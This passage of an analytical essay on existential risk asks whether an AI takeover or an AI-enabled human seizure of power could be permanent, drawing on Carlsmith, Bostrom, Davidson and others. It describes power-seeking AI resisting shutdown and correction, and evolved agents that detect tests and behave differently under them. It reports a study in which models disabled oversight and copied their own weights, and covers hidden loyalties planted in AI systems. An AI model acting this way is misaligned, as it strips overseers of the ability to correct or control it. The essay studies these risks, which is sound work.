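A society that recovered would be in danger again once it could build engineered viruses and advanced AI, as it eventually would. Rodriguez doubts that its members would refrain for long, even if they learned what happened before and decided not to build them. Every group of survivors would have to accept this restraint and keep to it for centuries, while any group that broke it would gain an advantage. The libraries people use to learn how to make vaccines could also help them develop new weapons sooner.

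The second attempt could matter more than the rebuilding. Suppose that today's civilisation has an 80% chance of getting safely through its most dangerous technologies, and that after a terrible plague the survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding. If they then face the same dangers with the same odds, their overall chance of success is

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

If they are poorer, more divided or less free, and their odds in the second attempt are only 60%, it becomes

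0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

Industry has a 95% chance of returning in both cases, but the plague reduces humanity's long-run prospects by 5% in the first and 29% in the second. Anyone who treats the chance of rebuilding as the chance of recovery could therefore underestimate the permanent damage almost sixfold.

Civilisation might also collapse more than once. With a 95% chance of rebuilding each time, humanity would have a 77% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. Later recoveries would probably be harder, since each society would use up more of the accessible coal and metal. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. However, Jehn reports a study of 30,000 years of archaeological data which found that societies with more frequent population declines tended to recover from them faster. Those were small societies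 losing part of their population, so the finding may not apply to a global collapse.

### Another intelligent species

Even if a plague killed every human, another species might eventually build a civilisation. Maher and Baum estimate that the Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, and one climate model that Ord cites allows about 2 billion. A billion years is 15 times as long as the period since the dinosaurs died out, and most of today's large mammals evolved within that period. Apes, crows and octopuses already solve problems and use tools. If the disease spared them, evolution would start from a much better position than it did a billion years ago.

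If humans died out, another technological species might never evolve. Life has existed for more than 3 billion years and has produced only one. Large dinosaurs lived for over 100 million years and left no sign of technology. Intelligence isn't a goal of evolution, and large brains need a lot of food, so more time may just produce more species without science. Our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because only an intelligent species could ask the question. Estimates of the probability that another technological species would evolve should therefore span a very wide range.

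If another civilisation could appear after a plague killed all humans, even extinction would be partly recoverable. If the chance of this is 40%, and the new civilisation's future would be worth half as much as ours, the expected value regained is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of what humanity's future would have been worth, leaving an expected loss of 80%. This wouldn't help anyone who died in the plague, and it wouldn't matter if only human life has value. It does count under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which isn't limited to humans.

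The size of the discount depends on how humanity goes extinct. A virus that infects only people would leave the rest of nature largely intact, while mirror bacteria might also kill many of the animals from which a successor species could evolve. After an extinction caused by AI, a successor might never take humanity's place if the AI systems were still running and using the planet for their own purposes.

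## The argument that an AI takeover could never be undone

Survivors of a plague can rebuild because the disease isn't trying to stop them. After an AI takeover, the systems that had taken power would still be running, and they might oppose every attempt to remove them. A persistent adversarial optimizer is a capable agent that goes on working against recovery and adapts to whatever the survivors do. The case for thinking that a takeover would be permanent depends on the AI being such an agent. In outline, it runs:

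1. A plague or a war doesn't plan against its survivors.
2. A misaligned AI in power has a lasting reason to keep people from regaining control, since they would probably shut it down or change its aims.
3. The AI can keep its advantage over people, and perhaps widen it.
4. The chance of recovery therefore starts low and shrinks.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He thought people would probably get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely, because an unfriendly one would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The gorilla comparison shows how one species can come to depend on a more capable one, but it doesn't support the claim that the more capable one would actively resist losing control, since people aren't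 working to suppress gorillas and some work to protect them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith contrasted a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to escape the cleaners. The AI would be trying to do both, possibly with more intelligence than the people who want to contain it. Carlsmith also drew on Ord's point that an AI that copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be very difficult to eradicate, and on Yudkowsky's argument that people can't foresee all the options open to a mind much more capable than their own. If Yudkowsky is right, survivors planning a revolt could never be sure they had thought of everything the AI might do.

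### A recovery rate that shrinks

Whether a takeover is permanent depends less on how hard recovery is at first than on how the difficulty changes. Let r(t) be the recovery rate at time t, meaning the chance per century that people regain control if they haven't already. Over a very short period dt, they fail to regain it with probability 1 − r(t)dt. Multiplying these probabilities together over the whole future gives

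P(never recovering) = exp(−∫ r(t) dt),

where the integral adds up the recovery rate from the takeover onwards. If that total is infinite, people eventually regain control. If it is finite, there is some chance that they never do.

At a constant 1% per century, the total over 100,000 years is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The chance that people still haven't regained control by then is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose the rate is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that. The total is

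0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2,

and exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, so there is an 82% chance that recovery never comes. The table shows how the result depends on the starting rate and on how quickly the rate falls.

| Rate at the start, per century | Rate halves every | Total | Chance of never recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never halves | Infinite | 0% |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.2 | 82% |
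| 10% | 500 years | 1 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 2 | 14% |
| 50% | 100 years | 1 | 37% |

An observer living under one of these regimes could easily misjudge whether it will last. After 1,000 years, the regime with the constant 1% rate has a 10% chance of having fallen, compared with 18% for the one whose rate starts at 10% and halves every century. The constant-rate regime is almost certain to fall eventually, but for about 2,000 years it is the less likely of the two to have fallen.

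A shrinking rate doesn't guarantee permanence either, because it may shrink too slowly. If the rate is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 1% in the tenth, the sum of the rates grows without limit and recovery is certain in theory. But the sum grows so slowly that people would still have a 19% chance of being out of power after a billion years, roughly when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

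Someone unsure which pattern applies should average the chances of recovery under each pattern rather than the rates. Equal confidence in the constant 1% and the halving 10% gives a 41% chance that people never recover. Averaging the rates first would wrongly make recovery certain, because the averaged rate never drops below 0.5%.

The formula also assumes that people don't die out before regaining control. If people under AI rule have a constant 1% chance per century of dying out and the same chance of regaining control, each is equally likely to happen first, so the chance of recovery is only 50%.

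Nobody has measured the rate r(t) for an AI takeover, so we can't use the model to determine whether one would be permanent. Under the model, anyone who believes a takeover would be permanent has to argue that r(t) would keep falling quickly for as long as there are people.

### Diseases and attackers can persist too

An AI takeover differs less from a plague than it first appears to. Carlsmith notes that a crashed plane does limited damage, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory gets harder to contain as it spreads. Carlsmith therefore treats the virus as the better analogy for misaligned AI.

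Evolution can also defeat countermeasures without any planning. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some always passed the test.

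A disease can also keep undoing the survivors' work, because microbes evolve resistance to drugs. Mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, might persist in soil and water indefinitely. But evolution responds only to pressures that organisms have already met, whereas an agent that plans can block recovery efforts in advance, for example by bombing a vaccine factory before it opens.

Human attackers can plan, so a group that released one plague could release another whenever the survivors began to rebuild. Such a group would be a persistent adversarial optimizer in the full sense. But its members would grow old and need food, and they might catch the diseases they released. A small group is therefore unlikely to keep up such a campaign for centuries, although AI might remove some of these limits for a regime that controlled a whole country.

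The argument applies to anything that keeps opposing recovery, whether or not it is an AI. Most plagues and wars don't, so it is usually right to treat them as easier to recover from than an AI takeover. It would be wrong to do so for a pandemic if an AI released it and then kept working against recovery.

### Would the AI want to keep power forever?

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that writers too quickly infer that an AI will pursue total power because power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't enslave humanity to increase tea drinking. To do that, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people,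 or want something else so much that their loss of power hardly mattered.

Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence that training doesn't naturally produce such extreme misalignment. Thorstad asked the model to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and explained why. The refusal is a good reply to the old picture of a machine that takes instructions literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. Carlsmith points out that a system seeking power would have every reason to learn and give the answers people want, so good answers reveal little about its aims.

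Thorstad's objection gives a reason to think an AI takeover is less likely. The argument about permanence starts after a takeover, when the AI has already shown that it will disempower people to get what it wants. Someone could accept the objection, put the chance of a takeover at 0.1%, and still think that a takeover would be irreversible.

But a reason to seize power isn't necessarily a reason to keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI with a fixed objective that makes no allowance for shutdown may count interruption as a loss and resist it, while a different objective could favour cooperating with people who want to intervene. An AI that took over to finish one large calculation might have no further use for power once it had the answer, but one that took over to keep a disease eradicated would never be finished, because the disease could always come back.

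Lasting opposition therefore requires aims that extend into the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems in general have such aims. But an AI that wants something only for the next week has less to gain from taking over the world, so the systems that do take over are more likely than most to have long-term aims.

### Could it keep its advantage?

Sienicki and Sienicki prove a limited version of the expectation that an AI controlling the world's resources would become steadily harder to remove. If an agent gains new options and can still use its old ones with no added drawbacks, the best outcome it can achieve never gets worse. But the proof covers only what the agent could achieve, and an AI might use its new options badly. In practice, acquiring resources also takes time and may provoke people to fight back.

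People would probably have their best chance of regaining control early on. Carlsmith lists several things a power-seeking AI might lack. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and much of the world's infrastructure needs human workers, who could refuse to run it. An AI that outperforms the best individual experts may also still lose to large organisations that have good technology and trustworthy AI systems of their own. If the AI survives this period, it can build robots to replace the workers it depends on, and people lose much of their leverage. This is the most concrete reason to expect the recovery rate to fall over time.

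The chance of recovery could still level off above zero. Hardware wears out, and an AI that lasts for thousands of centuries has to keep repairing or replacing everything it runs on. It may also build successors whose aims differ from its own, and then it faces the same alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Recovery rates for separate routes add up, so one route that stays open is enough to keep a takeover from being permanent. If some rare breakdown gave people a constant 0.01% chance per century of regaining control, half of all such regimes would fall within about 700,000 years, even if the AI had closed every other route.

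If the AI broke down, people wouldn't automatically regain control. They would have to be alive, notice what had happened and organise before another system took over. A capable AI would also expect its hardware to fail and could keep copies of itself in many places.

AI systems might also split into rival groups. This could help people if one side wanted human allies, or harm them if the fighting made the planet less habitable. Rivalry alone isn't enough to restore human influence, and Carlsmith notes that several misaligned systems with different aims might cooperate against people. Copies of one system might also coordinate better than any human organisation.

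People and AI systems might instead reach a bargain. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that people could destroy it only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. Rather than do that, they might agree to share power. He doubts that such a deal would last, because a system with long-term aims would still have reason to seek more power and many opportunities to get it. His doubt seems justified if the AI keeps getting stronger, but a deal might last a long time if neither side can defeat the other. People who still held a real share of power under that deal would not have been permanently disempowered.

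Sienicki and Sienicki require anyone who claims that an AI takeover would be permanent to explain what would rule out every realistic way to undo it. An AI that matches the best human strategists might rule out most of them. To rule out all of them for good, it would probably have to be so far ahead of people that they couldn't exploit its failures.

### Failed takeovers as warnings

Before any AI takes over the world, weaker ones may try and fail. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots. Weaker systems are easier to stop. They are also worse at judging when they will get caught, so they are more likely to act too early. An AI that tried to steal money or copy itself out of a laboratory would give its developers evidence that their training methods hadn't worked.

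Large failures could lead to changes well beyond the product that failed. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far fewer reactors, and that societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, expects that if AI improves gradually, people will notice misbehaving systems well before the problem becomes catastrophic.

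Carlsmith's figures are consistent with people stopping most takeover attempts. His original estimates imply that if power-seeking AI caused $1 trillion of damage, there would be a nearly two-in-three chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from 5% to more than 10%.

He nevertheless thinks relying on warnings would be overoptimistic. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts will fail, so warnings may become rarer though the underlying problem remains. If the ability to see why power is useful is closely related to the ability to see when seizing it won't work, the period of clumsy attempts could be short. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated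 the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions kept rising.

A partly successful attempt could also make later ones more likely to succeed. Carlsmith suggests that some AI systems might behave well for years because open rebellion isn't worth the risk, but rebel once other systems have thrown society into disorder.

Sienicki and Sienicki identify a further effect that could confuse anyone who measures progress by recoverability alone. Suppose weak AI systems have an 8% chance of taking over and people would recover from this three times in four. Much stronger systems have a 2% chance of taking over, and people would recover one time in 20. The total chance of permanent loss is

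0.08 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.039,

or 3.9%. If warnings then lead people to prevent every weak takeover, the chance of permanent loss halves to 1.9%. But the chance of recovering from a takeover, if one happens, drops from 61% to 5%. The world is safer, and the takeovers that remain possible are the worst ones.

Preparing in advance might also keep recovery possible after some takeovers that would otherwise be permanent.

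### Extremely costly or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers both recoverable and permanent losses of control, which are very different outcomes. If people could end AI rule by destroying every computer, they would lose much of modern medicine, banking and transport, and many might die in the disruption, but their descendants would govern themselves. In the terms used earlier, this would be a catastrophe that humanity recovered from.

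A takeover that people are able to undo can still be permanent in practice if undoing it would cause too much harm. People who live comfortably under AI rule may never agree to wreck the systems that feed them, and the harm from doing so grows as they become more dependent. The recovery rate therefore depends on what people are willing to do as well as on what the AI can prevent.

Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which could be true even if a path existed that nobody had found. Under a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, an AI that exceeds the scope its operators intended could count as a loss of control, even if they switch it off a minute later. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety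 organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found no consensus.

To separate these cases, Stix and colleagues rate each event by its severity and by how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and containing it may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. This scale works well for deciding when a government should step in. It has no clear place for a permanent takeover that leaves everyone alive, because Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain.

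Experiments on current AI systems can help show how hard a takeover would be to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. The report found that models couldn't yet reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. It also judged in February that AI agents couldn't work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

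Such results are evidence about how a takeover could begin. If models learn to hide copies of themselves on machines without the owners noticing, switching them off will become a much less realistic way to regain control. The *Singapore Consensus* aptly describes replication and resistance to shutdown as "precursor capabilities".

No experiment of this kind can show that regaining control is impossible. In every test, people still ran the power stations, the courts and the chip factories, and the researchers kept enough control to publish the results. A longer test couldn't show it either, since even a regime that had lasted 2,000 years might still fall. Evidence can show that an AI has blocked particular ways to regain control, but the claim that it would permanently block all of them has to rest on theory about agents more capable than any that exist.

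### The version that survives

The argument is strongest for an AI that has taken over completely, is far more capable than people, and has aims that give it a reason to hold power indefinitely. Such an AI could run its own power supply and factories, so people couldn't weaken it by refusing to work. It could also watch for organised resistance and anticipate its own failures. A low and falling recovery rate is then a reasonable estimate, though not a proven one, and a 60% chance of permanent loss is as reasonable an estimate as 95%.

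This argument doesn't apply to most alignment failures. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't resist attempts to stop it. An AI that seizes one company, or even one country, still faces opposition from everyone else. One that needs human workers has to avoid losing them. If people gradually lose influence because they have come to depend on AI, there may be no opponent. That loss might also be hard to reverse, but the reason would be dependence and competition, so it needs a separate argument.

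Applying the recovery odds of a complete takeover to every kind of misalignment would greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one in five of these catastrophes is a complete takeover with an 80% chance of being permanent. The others have a 1% chance of being permanent. The overall chance of permanent loss is

0.10 × (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.017,

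or 1.7%. An analyst who assumed that all misalignment catastrophes were as hard to reverse as a complete takeover would put it at 8%.

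## When misuse could be permanent: people seizing power with AI

Misuse of AI could be permanent too. A small group could use obedient AI to seize a country and then the world, and never give anyone else a say again. Comparing a plague with an AI takeover leaves out this case, and so can wrongly suggest that people can recover from misuse but not from misalignment.

As with an AI takeover, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an explanation of why the usual ways of correcting an abuse of power would fail. For human rulers, unlike AI systems, there is a long record of how such abuses are corrected.

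### How a small group could take a state

Seizing a government has always required many people to cooperate, with soldiers obeying, officials continuing to work, and others standing aside. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this requirement by doing the work of the soldiers and officials. They were most worried about systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

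80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes ways people might use AI to seize power. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. An insider at an AI company might give its systems a hidden loyalty, and those systems could pass it on to later ones they help build. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, but neither of these routes requires persuading an army to rebel.

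The group might not need force. In one scenario from the same profile, company executives supply the AI advisers, economic models and news filters that a government relies on. The executives could seize control outright, but they already get what they want through thousands of small recommendations.

No government today makes all the world's important decisions, so controlling one state isn't the same as controlling the world. But a coup in a country with a large lead in AI could be a big step towards it.

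AI already helps governments watch and control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that the features that enable this, such as centralised personal data and weak oversight, occur in democracies as well as dictatorships and don't require very advanced AI. But people still run these systems and can refuse to, so present-day surveillance is better evidence that AI can aid repression than that it could make repression permanent.

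### What has ended dictatorships

Long dictatorships most often change hands when the ruler dies. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats in power between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Of those who ruled for 20 years or more, 31% died in office, while revolts removed 24% and coups 10%.

When an autocrat dies in office, the regime usually stays in place. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by the same two researchers in Good Authority, compares the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with those who left office in other ways.

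| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| Share of fallen regimes replaced by democracy | 30% | 46% |

A death in office therefore led to democracy by the following year in only about 4% of cases (0.13 × 0.30), compared with 26% for other exits (0.57 × 0.46).

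This weakens a popular argument that AI might make dictatorships permanent by making rulers immortal, for instance by uploading them. Hutchinson gives immortality as a reason to expect longer-lasting dictatorships. But most regimes already survive the death of a ruler, so immortality would remove a threat that ends regimes slowly. It would matter most to rulers who govern without a strong party or army command. Their regimes collapsed after 22% of deaths, compared with 6% for more institutional dictatorships. Over 20 successions, or about 320 years at the average tenure of 16 years, those rates would leave 0.7% of the personal regimes standing and 29% of the others. A ruler who replaced a party and its generals with obedient machines would probably face the higher rate until AI made the ruler immortal.

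**Succession fights** are a related danger for autocrats, who avoid naming an heir because the heir can gather supporters and try to take power early. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept control of the security council, and the successor removed him from that post in January 2022. With an AI army, a ruler could leave instructions that take effect only at death, and an heir would have no officers to win over beforehand. Relatives and aides could still fight over who commands the machines, so AI would reduce this danger without removing it.

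An army that can't defect seems the most important change AI might bring, since it would defeat most revolts and coups. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, mass protests usually succeed when the security forces refuse to protect the ruler or step in to remove him. Truly loyal AI soldiers would never refuse. Even a strong human coalition can deter challengers, as Sudduth argues in *Replication data for The Rise Predicts the Fall* about leaders who come to power by overthrowing a whole regime.

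Not everyone agrees that AI systems would be that loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty at all, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because its behaviour will develop in ways no regime can predict or punish. If so, the ruler may well fall, but the public wouldn't necessarily regain power, because the AI systems that overthrew the ruler might keep it.

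**Economic decline** can bring down a ruler who can no longer pay soldiers and supporters. A largely automated economy would keep producing even if most citizens stopped working. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that such an economy would also create a growing number of redundant and disaffected people, but they would have little to bargain with.

The economy could still fail through bad decisions. Long-serving rulers surround themselves with people who agree with them, so they become poorly informed and make mistakes. An honest AI adviser might correct this if the ruler listened, but one trained to please the ruler would make it worse.

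Rival states are the threat to a dictatorship that AI inside the country can't remove. Foreign armies have occasionally deposed dictators, as in Iraq in 2003, and a free country nearby can shelter exiles and show people that another system works. A regime becomes safe from rival states only if it gets so far ahead of them that none can challenge it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead might grow that large. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader's proportional advantage stays constant when growth is steady but widens when growth keeps speeding up. Suppose an economy doubles in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and three months. A country one year ahead is 19% larger than its rival at the end of the first doubling, twice as large at the end of the third, and nearly five times as large at the end of the fifth,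 though the rival is still only a year behind. For the lead to become decisive, the growth has to continue long enough, and the rival mustn't steal the technology or attack first.

Removing most of these causes would make a regime last much longer without making it permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary dictatorship has a 5% chance of falling each year, and that rival states account for one percentage point of that. Half of such regimes would fall within 14 years. If AI removed every cause except rival states, half would fall within 69 years. Only a regime that had also removed the threat from rival states could be expected to last for thousands of years.

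The fall of a regime isn't necessarily a recovery either. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If the new rulers inherit the old rulers' AI army, people are no closer to governing themselves.

### Keeping the same aims for a million years

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes nearly impossible to change. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it technically feasible for an institution to keep pursuing the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument assumes that people can build AI systems that faithfully pursue the aims they are given.

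The argument has three steps. Digital storage can preserve a very detailed record of what the founders wanted, including AI minds that understand it. Copies of those minds can then run the institution and check each new generation of systems against the originals. Finally, an institution with overwhelming military and economic power can defend itself against rebels and spread backups widely enough to survive natural disasters. Past regimes could do none of this, since each generation of officials had to learn the founders' aims anew and could quietly drop them.

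Engineers know how to keep errors from building up in stored data, even over such long periods. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and at each check the institution restores all the copies to match the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupt at a given check is about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and about 1 in 2 billion with 11. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so it doesn't cover a flaw that all the copies shared from the start.

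The interpretation of a founder's values is harder to protect. A founder's views on property or religion might not settle what to do about digital minds or distant colonies. Finnveden and his co-authors can reply that the institution could consult a stored mind that reasons as the founder did. That would preserve the founder's way of making decisions, but the founder might have come to reject the results.

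Rulers might also change their minds. An immortal dictator might soften over a thousand years, or lose interest and give up power. Permanence would require a ruler whose important views never change or one who deliberately gives up the ability to revise the system's aims. Some founders would give up that ability, particularly if they feared that their successors or future selves would betray the cause. But the argument shows only that lock-in is feasible, and whoever seized power might not want it.

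In their argument about security, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. A dictator who held one country and faced an equally advanced rival would be much less secure.

Hutchinson also doubts lock-in on more general grounds, because the effects of what people do tend to fade within years or centuries, and new technology has often upset the existing balance of power. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-run future. These doubts are good reasons to think lock-in is well short of certain. They apply less to a world with a single government, because most past upsets came from rivals or successors that such a government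 might not have.

### Human rulers and machine rulers compared

Rule by humans would probably cause fewer deaths than rule by an AI. Hutchinson notes that people tend to have goals that make it useful to have other people around. Someone who wants to be admired, or even feared, needs other people, while an AI pursuing something unrelated to people might have no use for them.

But the fight for power could be extremely deadly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, and sorts the deliberate ones by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI systems intend the killing. In one story, robotics companies are fighting their own governments. One company releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most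 of humanity dies.

A ruler whose power was secure might also kill people. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation. The reader thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines. Another reader replied that most human desires concern other people, and that AI copies of people wouldn't satisfy those desires. The first reader expected AI companions to be just as satisfying. Neither estimated the chance of extinction after a human takeover, so there is no figure to compare with Greenblatt's 25% for an AI takeover, though the case for a lower figure after a human takeover seems reasonable.

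Rule by a human using AI and rule by an AI itself differ less in how permanent they would be. A human ruler can die, relent or lose control of the AI systems. But a ruler supported by loyal superhuman AI could use the same surveillance and weapons as an AI that ruled for itself, and would have the same reason to stop people from regaining control.

The hardest thing to compare is how good the world would be after each kind of takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. Training rewards AI systems for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. People who would seize the world are also likely to be unusually ruthless, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. A human ruler might also make worse mistakes than a very capable AI,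 though a ruler who took AI advice could avoid many of them.

Davidson also gives an argument against this view. AI values may be better than human values on average but far more varied, so the AI systems with bad values may have very bad ones. Suppose people's values score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems' values score 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and only people and systems scoring below 40 try to take over. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the people who try to take over have an average score of about 35, and the AI systems that try have an average of about 22.

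Davidson doubts that this cut-off is realistic. Whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its respect for law and people's freedom than on how good its long-term aims are, and an AI could lack that respect and still want people to flourish. But his optimism relies heavily on how pleasant AI systems were when he wrote, and he concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. Commenters added that such training often produces goals nobody intended, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead.

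One commenter thought Davidson's arguments supported the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would be better on average but with a lot of uncertainty. This reading seems better if the AI's aims have little to do with people, but it is less convincing if the choice is between a mildly misaligned AI and a sadist. A ruler who deliberately kept people suffering could create a world worse than an empty one, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to do so.

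### Who holds power, and how securely

The chance of recovery depends on who holds power afterwards and how easily others can remove them, not on whether the cause was misuse or misalignment. A human regime with a loyal AI army and no foreign rivals may be much harder to remove than a misaligned AI that controls only one company.

Misuse could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few humans available to control it. In that case, the plotters would lose their freedom along with everyone else.

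Giving all misuse the recovery odds of a pandemic therefore leaves out the cases that matter most for permanent loss. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One in 20 of these catastrophes is a seizure of world power with a 60% chance of being permanent, and the rest have a 1% chance of being permanent. The overall chance of permanent loss is

0.10 × (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.004,

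or 0.4%, and about three quarters of it comes from the seizures of power. An analyst who used the 1% for every case would arrive at 0.1%.

Because the two causes overlap, one defence could address both. 80,000 Hours recommends alignment audits, which search an AI system for hidden aims, as a defence against people who train AI to serve their own interests. In a thorough audit, the auditors would look for both a secret loyalty to a company executive and a goal that nobody intended, so they wouldn't have to know in advance which one the system might have.

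## Counting only people alive now, or future generations too

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The difference in deaths between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was larger overall because only extinction ends human history, though he expected most people to disagree.

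His comparison separates the loss of people alive now from the loss of everything that would have come after them. A plague that humanity recovers from mainly kills people alive now, while a permanent takeover can destroy humanity's future without killing anyone. Which is worse therefore depends on how much weight we give the future.

### How ordinary people answer

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the 99% war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap between adjacent outcomes was larger.

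Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about long-term consequences. The last described a very long future without war, crime or depression that humanity would have if it survived. The table shows how many participants judged the gap between 80% and 100% to be larger.

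| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer, but a short reminder changed many answers. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. The high figures in the last row are harder to apply to real risks because the scenario guaranteed both recovery and a wonderful future.

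People who work on these risks value the outcomes differently from the public. Among 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 86% judged, without prompting, that the gap before extinction was larger. Their rankings of AI risks may therefore differ from the public's even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Yet Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities, behind healthcare, homelessness, and law and order.

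The median American in the same research put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's top priority. In a later experiment, some participants first considered the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the probability of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. People's statements about the value of the future are therefore a weak guide to what they would give up for it.

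### The ranking under each view

The usual longtermist argument relies on Bostrom's assumption that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calls this the total view. On this view, the loss from extinction includes all the future lives it would prevent.

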